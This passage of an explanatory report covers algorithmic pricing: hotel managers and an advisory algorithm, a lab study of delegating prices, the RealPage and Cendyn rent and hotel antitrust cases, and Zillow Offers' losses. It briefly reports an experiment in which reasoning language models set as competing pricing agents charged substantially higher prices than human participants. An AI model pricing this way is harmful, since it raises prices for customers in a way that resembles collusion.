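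The data are evidence against some other motives. An adviser who cared about revenue but not costs would recommend prices that were too low, and one who wanted hotels to avoid competing would recommend prices that were too high. But managers responded almost identically to proposed increases and proposed cuts. A proposed 1% move in either direction made a price change about 16% more likely at any given time.

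The researchers inferred the exaggeration from how managers behaved. Managers who gave too little weight to any outside advice, perhaps out of algorithm aversion, would also respond weakly to honest recommendations. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that managers judge the exaggeration correctly. The adviser might also exaggerate by accident, since a company that failed to tone down a noisy forecast would recommend changes that were too large. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the adviser choose the best degree of exaggeration, the estimated gains from delegation stayed similar. The case for delegation therefore depends less on whether the adviser meant to exaggerate than on the managers' inaction.

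### What full delegation would gain

Garcia and colleagues compared each arrangement with never changing a price. With the managers in charge, the hotels avoided only 1% to 3% of the losses that inaction would have caused, before counting the managers' effort. Full delegation to an honest algorithm would have avoided between 4% and 36%, depending on the hotel. These percentages are shares of the loss from wrong prices, not increases in profit. The study does not give the figures in euros.

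A delegated algorithm sets the price at x and misses y and z. The share of the loss it avoids is therefore its share of the information that determines the best price:

σx² / (σx² + σy² + σz²)

Each σ² is the variance of one part. The algorithm's information explained roughly a third of the variation in the best price at the resort hotel with the most to gain, and 4% at the one with the least to gain, where the manager knew or could find out almost everything worth knowing.

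Overall, the managers' information was more valuable than the algorithm's. Garcia and colleagues describe it as at least five times as valuable, but their published estimates for the pooled data imply that it was a little over twice as valuable, accounting for 69% of the variation against the algorithm's 31%. But managers rarely had time to use what they knew. About 80% of the gain from delegation would come from changing prices more often, 10% from ending the exaggeration in the advice and 10% from sparing managers the work of processing information.

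The hotels never actually delegated their prices, so this result is a calculation. It assumes that the algorithm would have the same information after delegation, which may be too optimistic. Managers regularly told the adviser about local demand, and if they stopped once they no longer set prices, the algorithm would have less information. The result also depends on how busy managers are. In a simulation where the cost of effort varied much more, so that managers more often had time to spare, keeping them in charge beat delegation as long as they held enough of the information.

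A hotel could probably get much of the gain without giving up control by letting the algorithm's price take effect unless the manager changes it. Some pricing companies already offer exception review, and Zalando uses the algorithm's price as the default. A hotel manager who knew about the absent chef could still override a price, and the other 1,999 would keep up with demand. Garcia and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

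They do suggest why hotels might prefer recommendations to delegation even when this costs them money. Algorithm aversion may play a part. The adviser also has a reason to leave the final decision to the manager, who is then responsible for a bad price while the adviser largely escapes liability. It is hard to show afterwards whether poor advice or poor management caused a bad season.

Fear of blame can also distort decisions in the opposite direction. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) analyses people who have something to lose by rejecting advice, such as a doctor who is afraid to skip a test that an algorithm has recommended. They follow the advice more often than its information justifies. Better-designed recommendations can reduce the losses from this overreliance but not remove them. A hotel manager who has to explain to an owner every departure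 from the recommended price could be in the same position.

### When a competitor can delegate too

The hotel calculation leaves out how competitors respond. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) studied these responses in a laboratory experiment with 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam.

Participants played in pairs, each running a firm that sold the same product and had no costs. In every round they chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers would each pay up to 4. They all bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal. Participants played five games with changing opponents, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

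The algorithm learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms in a simulated market. It charges 4, the most profitable price for the two firms together, as long as both firms charged 4 in the previous round. If the competitor undercuts it, the algorithm drops its price to 1 and returns to 4 only after both firms have charged 1. When both firms charge 4, each earns 120 per round. A firm that undercuts at 3 earns 180 in that round but only 30 in the next, when both charge 1. Undercutting the algorithm therefore earns 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4.

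A third of the participants always set prices themselves. Another third could delegate to the algorithm at the start of each game, but then had to accept its prices until that game ended. The rest could adopt it as an adviser and override its recommendation in any round. All participants practised against the algorithm beforehand, and the two groups that could adopt it saw how profitable it had been in an earlier experiment.

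| | No algorithm | Full delegation available | Recommendations available, with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adoption | – | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Average market price, fifth game | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Letting people override the algorithm raised adoption by 29 percentage points, though adoption fell over time whether or not they had that option. The market price here is the lower of the two firms' prices. By the last game, prices were highest where nobody could use the algorithm, because people who set their own prices had gradually learned to keep them high. Normann and colleagues had expected the algorithm to raise prices.

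When participants could delegate fully, two firms that both did so always charged 4. But about half of the markets had one algorithm and one person. In roughly a third of these, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm, matched its price of 1 for a round and then undercut it again. Participants who had delegated earned 21 per round against such an opponent, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets, which discouraged people from delegating again. The undercutters also earned less than they could have by charging 4. Normann and colleagues think they cared more about beating the other player than about their own earnings.

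Where participants could override the algorithm, most adopted it but then didn't follow it. They often undercut a recommended price of 4. When it recommended 1, they chose a higher price between 32% and 43% of the time. This prolonged the price war, even though raising the price seems cooperative, because the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both firms had charged 1. When both firms adopted the algorithm but could override it, they earned an average of 69 each per round, against 120 when both delegated fully. Each override may have looked sensible on its own, but together they disrupted a strategy that works only if people follow it completely.

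### Whose profit the algorithm serves

The extra profit that seems to favour delegation came entirely from customers. All 60 of them bought at any price up to 4, so a higher price moved money from them to the firms and created no value. Overrides reduced the participants' profit and left their customers better off.

A hotel price that follows demand rises in busy weeks but also falls in quiet ones, when a cheaper room may attract a guest who would otherwise have stayed at home. Garcia and colleagues did not measure how guests would fare if managers delegated pricing to the algorithm. They chose hotels that were not next door to another client of the same adviser, to reduce the risk that the algorithm was coordinating prices between neighbours. They note that delegation might raise profits by more than they estimate if rival hotels benefit from the more responsive prices, and some of that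 additional profit could come from guests.

Evidence from petrol stations suggests that this concern also applies outside the laboratory. Normann and colleagues cite a study of German stations by Assad and co-authors, which found higher margins in two-station markets when both stations used a pricing algorithm. When only one did, margins were similar to those under human pricing. A firm that judges its algorithm by profit alone cannot tell whether higher profits come from forecasting demand better or from no longer competing. Lawsuits over rent-pricing software depend on that distinction.

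Delegation also removes the person who might notice that the algorithm is optimising for the wrong goal. In the hotel model, delegation produces honest prices only because the adviser and the hotel have the same interests except over the effort. Suppose an algorithm maximises revenue, and each occupied room costs €25 to clean and supply. Cutting the price from €100 to €90 raises sales from 30 rooms to 34 and revenue from €3,000 to €3,060, but the contribution falls from €2,250 to €2,210. The adviser could present the higher revenue as a success. A manager who knew the cleaning bill would have rejected the cut, but under full delegation no manager reviews the price.

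*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that supply pricing tools have interests of their own. An online marketplace that takes a commission on sales benefits from higher prices, and a software vendor keeps its subscribers by steering them away from price wars. In the paper's experiment, participants built simple pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial products. Some versions of the dashboard added a warning about price wars, ready-made strategies or advice from a language model, and most of these additions raised market prices. When language models competed in place of people, models that reason before answering charged substantially more than the human participants did, while models without that ability charged low prices.

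A hotel that wants to delegate should therefore make contribution the goal, set a minimum and maximum price, and find out whether neighbouring hotels use the same adviser. It could then compare contribution and occupancy on a random selection of delegated dates with the results on dates its manager still prices. This would replace the simulated gain of 4% to 36% with a measured one, though the hotel still wouldn't know how much of the gain came from guests.

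## Rent-pricing software: who is liable when competitors follow one model

RealPage is the largest supplier of software that recommends rents for American apartment buildings. Many of its clients compete for the same tenants. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that legal experts thought this way of setting rents could lead to cartel-like behaviour. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025.

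The issue is whether competitors who follow one model have agreed on prices, even if they never spoke to each other and each was free to reject the model's recommendation.

### How the software arrived at a rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its settlement with RealPage, describes three products. AI Revenue Management and YieldStar drew on confidential data from competing landlords. Lease Rent Options used figures that landlords entered, which sometimes included confidential data.

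For the first two products, RealPage took rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts directly from landlords' property-management software. RealPage and its clients also phoned and emailed competing buildings for figures. RealPage then trained statistical and machine-learning models on data from many landlords. One model in AI Revenue Management predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment, and two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew. These predictions helped the software estimate supply and demand at a landlord's building and recommend a rent for each floor plan.

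Special rules, or "guardrails", could then change the rent the model had calculated. One raised the rent once a floor plan reached its target occupancy. The Justice Department alleges that others set a minimum and a maximum based on competitors' data, but that only the minimum was binding. If the minimum is $1,900 and the maximum $2,200, a landlord sees $1,900 when the model calculates a best rent of $1,850, but may see $2,250 when it calculates $2,250. Such a rule pushes rents up even when the model's forecasts are sound.

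### What the Justice Department alleged

The Justice Department accused RealPage and the landlords of breaking antitrust law by sharing confidential data and by agreeing to use software designed to align their prices. It alleged that landlords also discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-pricing software, because competitors could not match its store of confidential data.

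Some of the disputed features affect human oversight. An "auto-accept" function lets the software set prices. The settlement also targets obstacles to overriding a price and incentives to accept one. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) refers to a broader allegation that the recommendations raised market prices even when landlords did not accept them. This could happen if a manager who would have charged $2,000 sees a recommendation of $2,100 and settles on $2,050. The records would show an override even though the recommendation had raised the rent by $50.

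No court has decided whether these allegations are true. RealPage settled without a trial or any admission, according to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The company denies wrongdoing, and National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes its side complaining of "a great deal of misinformation".

### When similar prices amount to an agreement

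Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone who suffers a loss from a violation can sue for three times that loss. But charging the same price as a competitor is not illegal in itself.

Suppose two landlords on the same street each rent out 90 of their 100 apartments at $2,000 a month, which brings in $180,000. If one cuts its rent to $1,900 and the other does not, the first rents out 97 apartments and takes in $184,300, while the second rents out only 80 and takes in $160,000. If both cut, each rents out 91 and takes in $172,900. Each landlord takes in more by cutting, whatever the other does, but both take in more if neither cuts than if both do.

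If the landlords agree to stay at $2,000, they are fixing prices. But each might also stay there independently, because it can see the other's advertised rents and expects the other to match any cut within days. That is legal, and since the rents look the same either way, courts require evidence beyond parallel prices. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about casino hotels, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit lists three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances.

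Liability is harder to determine when competitors share a software supplier. A landlord's licence with a software company is a vertical agreement, so courts weigh its harm to competition against its benefits, whereas a price agreement between competitors is horizontal and illegal whatever its effects. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) each deal with the same firm (the hub) and also have an agreement with one another (the rim). With shared pricing software, the hub and spokes are usually easy to identify, so the dispute is about whether the landlords agreed with one another.

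### Two rulings on casino hotels

Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on Cendyn's pricing software. In both cases, hotel guests sued Cendyn and several casino hotels. The courts had to decide only whether the guests' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

| | *Gibson v. Cendyn* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Ninth Circuit, 15 August 2025 | Third Circuit, 29 July 2026 |
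| Agreement at issue on appeal | Each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn | An agreement among the hotels to follow Cendyn's prices |
| Hotels' confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another | Cendyn allegedly pooled the data to advise all of them |
| Alleged acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Alleged limits on overrides | Only staff with permission could override | Only staff with permission, in "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did |
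| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

The Las Vegas guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim during the appeal, leaving the claim that the software licences, taken together, had raised room rates. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim because nothing in the licences restricted how a hotel could compete. The hotels had adopted the software separately over about a decade and did not have to use the prices it recommended. The judges said it was not enough that several competitors had hired the same supplier and prices had then risen. They added that the hotels would undoubtedly have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

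The Atlantic City guests kept their hub-and-spoke claim, which alleged that each hotel knew the recommendations relied on confidential data from all of them and expected the others not to undercut it. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. Casino hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms, because their guests also gamble. In 2017, gambling brought in about 72% of the casinos' revenue and rooms only 11%, according to state figures cited by the Third Circuit. Keeping rates high as occupancy fell therefore seemed to go against each hotel's own interest, unless it knew its competitors would do the same.

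A lower court dismissed the Atlantic City case partly because the hotels adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The Third Circuit said the alleged conspiracy consisted of using the software together, regardless of when each hotel started using it. Software that learns from new data might also become a means of collusion years after a firm buys it.

The hotels argued that they could override any price. The Third Circuit accepted this but held that prices are fixed once competitors agree on them, even if the competitors sometimes depart from them. The guests' claim might have failed if the hotels had routinely charged other prices, but the 90% acceptance rate and the obstacles to overriding supported it.

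The 90% figure is weaker evidence than the Third Circuit's opinion suggests. In both cases it came from Cendyn's own statements about its clients, so it cannot explain why the results differed. It also depends on what Cendyn counted, because the hotel managers studied by Garcia and colleagues usually copied the recommendation when they changed a price but seldom changed one. Even if the 90% rate is accurate, it might mean only that the forecasts were good.

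The use of confidential data distinguishes the two rulings more convincingly. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim can proceed if competitors allegedly pooled such data to produce recommendations, and will fail otherwise. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) also finds the rulings largely compatible, and notes that the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might have changed if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information.

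Control over the final price still matters for liability. In May 2026 a federal judge in New Jersey allowed the state's claims against RealPage and most of the landlords it had sued to proceed. Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, attributes this to the state's allegation that all but one of the landlords had largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage. A contractual right to reject prices therefore does little for a firm's defence unless its managers use it.

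The Third Circuit sent the case back to the lower court without making a finding about how Cendyn's software works. There, the guests will need evidence to support their allegations.

### What RealPage and the landlords agreed to

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

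The software may now generally use only the landlord's own data and public information to calculate a rent. As an exception, if a building has less than two years of history, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may still train its models on competitors' confidential data, but the data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in effect. Its existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models must not distinguish between any areas within the country.

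Other terms are meant to return decisions to the landlords:

- Each landlord must choose its own auto-accept settings.
- RealPage may not hinder overrides, and may neither require landlords to accept its prices nor reward them for doing so.
- If prices can exceed the ceiling by some percentage, they must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage, which the landlord sets. With a floor of $1,900 and a ceiling of $2,200, a landlord who chose 5% could see rents from $1,805 to $2,310.

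RealPage must also stop surveying competing buildings and keep pricing strategy out of its user meetings. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension, and the Justice Department can inspect the software's code.

The American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement terms would stop RealPage from continuing to recommend above-market rents. The new rules on data and guardrails remove the most direct ways of coordinating prices, but competing landlords can still use recommendations from models trained on the same past leases. The Justice Department considers this unlikely to harm competition because apartment buildings compete locally and the models cannot distinguish areas smaller than a state. That prediction is reasonable, and the monitor's annual reports may show whether it was right.

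Several landlords have settled separately. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units according to Courthouse News, settled with the Justice Department and agreed to pay nine states $7 million. It also promised the states that it would not set rents with RealPage, WSOC-TV reports. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved that settlement in June 2026 (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Willow Bridge reached a deal with the Justice Department in July (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*).

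The largest payment, nearly $360 million, goes to renters under settlements that a federal court in Tennessee approved on 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The defendants that settled deny all wrongdoing. Other claims may continue, since renters asked a federal court in Tennessee in early October to certify a class for antitrust claims over the software (Monterose, 2026, *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit*).

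State governments are still suing RealPage. A North Carolina court refused to dismiss the states' claims despite the company's deal with the Justice Department (Perlman, 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). In July, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. The private settlements bar them from also seeking damages on their residents' behalf (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). A judge cancelled the District of Columbia's jury trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

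### State laws on pricing algorithms

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any pricing method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law does not limit this data to confidential data. Nobody may use or supply such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce another person into adopting its recommended price. Lawsuits are also easier to start because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. The ban on coercion could matter for vendors that pressure clients to accept prices, though courts have yet to settle how much pressure counts as coercion.

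New York's law, section 340-b of the General Business Law, covers only housing. It took effect on 15 December 2025, and Multifamily Dive describes it as the first statewide ban on using algorithms to set rents. The law prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". It also prohibits anyone from helping landlords agree not to compete, including by supplying such software.

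RealPage challenged the ban on landlords as a restriction on free speech, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the attorney general from enforcing the ban. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the ban did not distinguish between public and confidential data. The judge read it to mean that a landlord could break the law by following the advice of a consultant who had only studied advertised rents. The judge called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). The ban on helping landlords to coordinate remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue under either part. On 14 October the attorney general asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage was opposing that request at the end of the month,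 according to Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026).

A separate New York law covers prices tailored to individual customers. Businesses that use personal data to set such prices must tell the customer, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" (Clark Hill, *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*). Retailers challenged this rule too, but a judge dismissed their case in October 2025.

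From 1 July 2027, New Jersey's FAIR Act, signed in July 2026, will prohibit landlords from paying for services that coordinate rents using competitors' confidential information. It exempts spreadsheets that use no AI and need human analysis. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the Act treats information as nonpublic unless it is available free of charge. Under the proposed judgment that the Justice Department (2026) filed in the North Carolina case, a subscription fee does not by itself make information nonpublic. A landlord could therefore buy market data that the proposed federal judgment allows and still break New Jersey's law.

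### The case for shared software

Good forecasts can help a landlord compete. A manager who learns in March that 15 tenants are likely to leave in June can cut rents early enough to avoid empty apartments. Software that responds to a building's own bookings and vacancies both raises and lowers rents. RealPage claims its software benefits both renters and housing providers, according to REI INK's *RealPage Sues to Stop Unconstitutional New York Law Banning Lawful Speech*.

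The Third Circuit cites theoretical work by the economists Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that better forecasts make firms more tempted to undercut one another when customers are willing to pay high prices. Better forecasting could therefore make collusion harder to maintain.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief*, supporting the hotels in a Cendyn case, warns against exposing companies to triple damages merely for licensing the same software as a competitor. In the Atlantic City case, the centre asked whether petrol stations would break the law if they all put the same pricing formula into Excel. The Third Circuit agreed that they would not, but said the guests had also alleged an exchange of confidential information.

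This defence is strong when the software uses a landlord's own records and public data, but much weaker when it uses a competitor's current leases. Those leases might improve a forecast, but they also reveal the competitor's prices, and the landlord can tell without them that its own building is emptying.

### What a pricing manager must be able to show

A manager whose software also advises competitors should be able to show that the firm chose it for its own reasons and did not discuss the choice with those competitors. The firm also needs the vendor to state in writing what data the model was trained on and what data it uses for each recommendation. The Third Circuit did not expect the hotel guests to explain how Cendyn's software worked before they had access to its records, but a firm that relies on such software every day will be poorly placed to defend itself if it cannot explain how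 the software works.

Freedom to reject a price has to exist in practice. The manager should know who can override a price, how long that takes, and whether the vendor tracks or discourages overrides. Arnold & Porter advise companies to check the software and the licence for limits on overrides. Rejecting every tenth recommendation just to lower the acceptance rate would cost money and prove nothing. A short note made at the time, such as "cut from $2,000 to $1,940 because 12 of our 100 apartments are empty", is better evidence. For prices that take effect automatically, the firm can record why it chose the limits and who reviews them.

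Some ordinary ways of getting managers to follow a model's recommendations become risky when competitors share the software. Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on their overrides, much as Zara used revenue scores to promote its own model, but Cendyn was also advising the hotels' competitors. A firm that measures its overrides should not share the results with the vendor.

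## Zillow Offers: buying houses on a model's price forecast

A hotel or landlord can correct a bad price within days, but a company that buys a house based on a price forecast has already spent the money when it learns, months later, whether the forecast was right. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, bought thousands of houses this way between 2018 and 2021 through a business called Zillow Offers. In November 2021 it closed the business, wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce.

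Much of what outsiders know about the pricing comes from investors who sued Zillow. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) draws on five unnamed former employees and on reports in The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider. Zillow denied fraud and agreed to settle before trial, so no court has decided whether these accounts are accurate.

### How Zillow set an offer

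Zillow has published free estimates of home values, known as Zestimates, since 2006. In April 2018 it began making cash offers to homeowners in Phoenix and Las Vegas. When an owner accepted, Zillow bought the house, repaired it and listed it for sale, a business known as instant buying or iBuying. Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in February 2019, wanted Zillow to be buying 5,000 homes a month within five years.

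At first, people helped set each price. According to the complaint, Zillow's pricing staff started with the Zestimate and adjusted it. Other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how much its value would change in the meantime. If the owner was interested in the offer, Zillow sent a team to inspect the house and deducted the cost of repairs. An analyst who knew the local market could correct the estimate, and an inspector could find problems missing from the data, such as a leaking roof.

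In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer for some houses. By June the practice applied to about 900,000 homes in 23 markets, although an inspection still came before the final offer.

Zillow charged sellers a fee, much like an estate agent's commission, and did not plan to profit from rising prices. Zillow (2021) said in an earnings call that it aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the homes it sold. To do that, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead.

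### Missed targets and higher offers

In the first quarter of 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast, so its offers lagged behind the market. As a result, Zillow made 5.49% before interest on the homes it sold, well above its own limit. But few owners accepted its offers, and it bought only 1,856 homes, barely more than in the previous quarter.

Allen Parker, Zillow's chief financial officer, told analysts that purchases were "not quite at the pace we planned". The Wall Street Journal reported that, inside the company, a senior vice president called the shortfall "code red". Opendoor, the largest instant buyer, was pulling ahead.

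The investors allege that executives then raised offers above the prices that the models and analysts had produced, under a plan called Project Ketchup. A former data scientist said Zillow added a "gross pricing overlay" to the price from the analysts' spreadsheet. The first overlay, around the start of June, raised offers by about 4% on average. By July the total increase had reached 7% to 8%.

A former analyst who priced houses in one western market described a similar addition that began in about March. He could change other values in his spreadsheet but not this one. It started at around $10,000 a house, and the largest he remembered was $100,000. The system added $75,000 to one house he had priced at $800,000. About 10% of offers included an addition at first, and 90% did by September.

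When a house failed to sell within two or three months, Zillow sometimes asked the analyst to find out why. He always concluded that it would have sold at his own price. Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, so he had a motive to conclude this, but his colleagues also complained. They told the machine-learning team that the additions were too high, and the team insisted that the additions were correct.

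Zillow also made its offers more attractive by deducting less for repairs. One former manager said average repair spending fell from $8,000–$10,000 a house to about $4,500. Another former employee said Zillow cut the rates it paid contractors by roughly 20%. According to the complaint, many contractors then turned the work down, and houses sat unrepaired while Zillow bought more.

Purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. There was little warning in the accounts, which showed a 5.76% return on homes sold in the second quarter. Houses take months to resell, so Zillow had probably bought most of those homes before the first 4% overlay.

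In the earnings call, Barton said Zillow had been unable to forecast prices accurately and had made errors in both directions. According to Parker, Zillow decided to grow after its first-quarter results, when its forecasts were not keeping up with the market. In the second half of the year prices kept rising, but much more slowly, and Zillow was left with houses that had cost more than it could expect to sell them for.

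### What the closure cost

On 18 October 2021 Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of repairs and a lack of capacity. On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business. It attributed a $304 million write-down to having bought houses in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Severance, cancelled contracts and other closing costs would add $175 million to $230 million, bringing the total to between $719 million and $799 million.

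Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter, less than a third of the number it bought (Michigan Public, 2021). The value of its unsold houses rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to the balance sheet in Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2*. According to the complaint, Zillow had overpaid for more than 9,700 homes and had about as many purchases still to complete. Just before the closure, Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, citing Bloomberg.

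The job cuts affected about 1,600 to 2,000 people, depending on whether Zillow had just over 6,400 employees, as Michigan Public reported, or roughly 8,000, as the Inquirer reported.

Three months later, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that the houses were selling faster and at better margins than it had projected. The company seems to have been too optimistic about prices in the summer and somewhat too pessimistic in November.

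### A thin margin and a small error

Suppose Zillow expects to resell a house for $400,000. Buying, repairing, maintaining and selling it will cost $392,000 after subtracting the seller's fee, which leaves a profit of $8,000, or 2%. If the house sells for 5% less than forecast, it brings in $380,000 and Zillow loses $12,000. The company would need the expected profit on three such houses to cover the loss on two.

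A delay has the same effect. Business Insider reported that holding a house cost Zillow an average of about $225 a day in interest, taxes, insurance and maintenance. At that rate, 36 extra days waiting for a contractor would cost $8,100, more than the whole profit. A buyer of houses therefore has to forecast how long repairs and sales will take, as well as the price.

Zillow's actual results changed by far more than 5%, from a return of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 house, this is the difference between making about $23,000 and losing $20,000 to $28,000.

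When a company buys many houses, its model's mistakes about individual houses, such as misjudging a kitchen, may offset each other, but a mistake about how fast prices are rising across the country affects every house at once. Barton said Zillow could probably fix its forecasting in most markets, but it would also have to grow many times larger to be competitive and profitable. At that size, a bad forecast could endanger the whole company.

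### Why the errors in completed purchases do not average out

A company that buys houses using a model's price forecasts can lose money even if the forecasts are right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Owners know about problems the model may miss, such as damp in the cellar or noise from next door, and can ask an estate agent for a second opinion. They tend to refuse offers that are too low and accept those that are too high.

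Suppose Zillow makes offers on 3,000 houses and would break even at $400,000 each. The model prices a third of them $20,000 too low, a third correctly and a third $20,000 too high, so its average error is zero. Zillow said about 10% of serious sellers accepted its offers. The table uses that overall rate for offers without an overlay, but the rate for each group is invented. The last column shows what might happen if Zillow added an overlay of 7%, or $28,000, to every offer.

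| Model's price | Offers made | Accepted without overlay | Accepted with $28,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 120 |
| $400,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 240 |
| $420,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 390 |
| All houses | 3,000 | 300 | 750 |
| Average overpayment per house bought | | $9,333 | $35,200 |

Without the overlay, Zillow overpays by an average of $9,333 per house, more than the $8,000 profit in the earlier example. With the overlay, Zillow buys two and a half times as many houses and overpays by an average of $35,200, of which $28,000 comes from the overlay and $7,200 from the sellers' choices. The total overpayment rises from $2.8 million to $26.4 million.

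Zillow's published accuracy check could easily have missed this problem. In February 2021 Stan Humphries, its chief analytics officer, said that when owners refused an offer and sold their homes in the traditional way, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. But that comparison leaves out every house that Zillow bought. In the example without an overlay, the 2,700 refused offers are too low by an average of only $1,037, or about 0.3%, even though the 300 accepted offers are 2.3% too high.

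A firm in this position should measure its errors on the houses it actually buys, and lower its offers to allow for sellers choosing which ones to accept. It should also treat a sudden rise in acceptances as a possible sign of overpaying. Lower offers mean fewer purchases, though, and Zillow was already behind on its target.

### Who controlled the prices

Investors allege that executives overrode the Zillow Offers algorithm on a very large scale, which would contradict the common account that it bought houses without human oversight. Business Insider's sources blamed "the overexuberance of human managers" more than a fault in the software. An overlay changes thousands of offers without anyone examining a single house, whereas shop staff who overrule a markdown at least look at the product category.

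The models were also at fault, since Zillow said its forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It is unclear how far the additions were management's choice. The data scientist said Zillow raised offers without changing its algorithms. But the analyst believed the additions to his prices reflected where the machine-learning team expected the market to be in 60 to 90 days, though he could not say exactly why he thought so. If he was right, part of the alleged override was a correction based on another forecast, and it was the analyst who lost control of the price.

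Zillow was making 5.49% when it wanted to be within 2% of breaking even, so some increase in its offers was reasonable. By rough arithmetic, paying 4% more would have reduced the return to about 1.5%. Paying 7% to 8% more would have produced a loss of about 1.5% to 2.5%, even if prices had continued to exceed the forecasts by as much as before. The later increases made sense only if Zillow had reason to expect the market to accelerate, but the market slowed.

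The write-down came to about 7.5% of the cost of Zillow's unsold houses, close to the average overlay that the data scientist remembered. This supports his account only weakly, because the write-down also allowed for selling costs and lower expectations of the market.

Executives monitored the business on a dashboard updated daily, but the measures the complaint lists, such as offers made, offers accepted and homes bought, all concern volume. Project Ketchup was a success on those measures. The analysts, who were most likely to notice an overpriced house, could no longer change the final figure.

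Zillow could have tested the overlay as the car-parts retailer tested its merchants' overrides, by leaving it off a random tenth of its offers. A few months of resales would then have shown what the extra purchases cost.

### The investors' lawsuit

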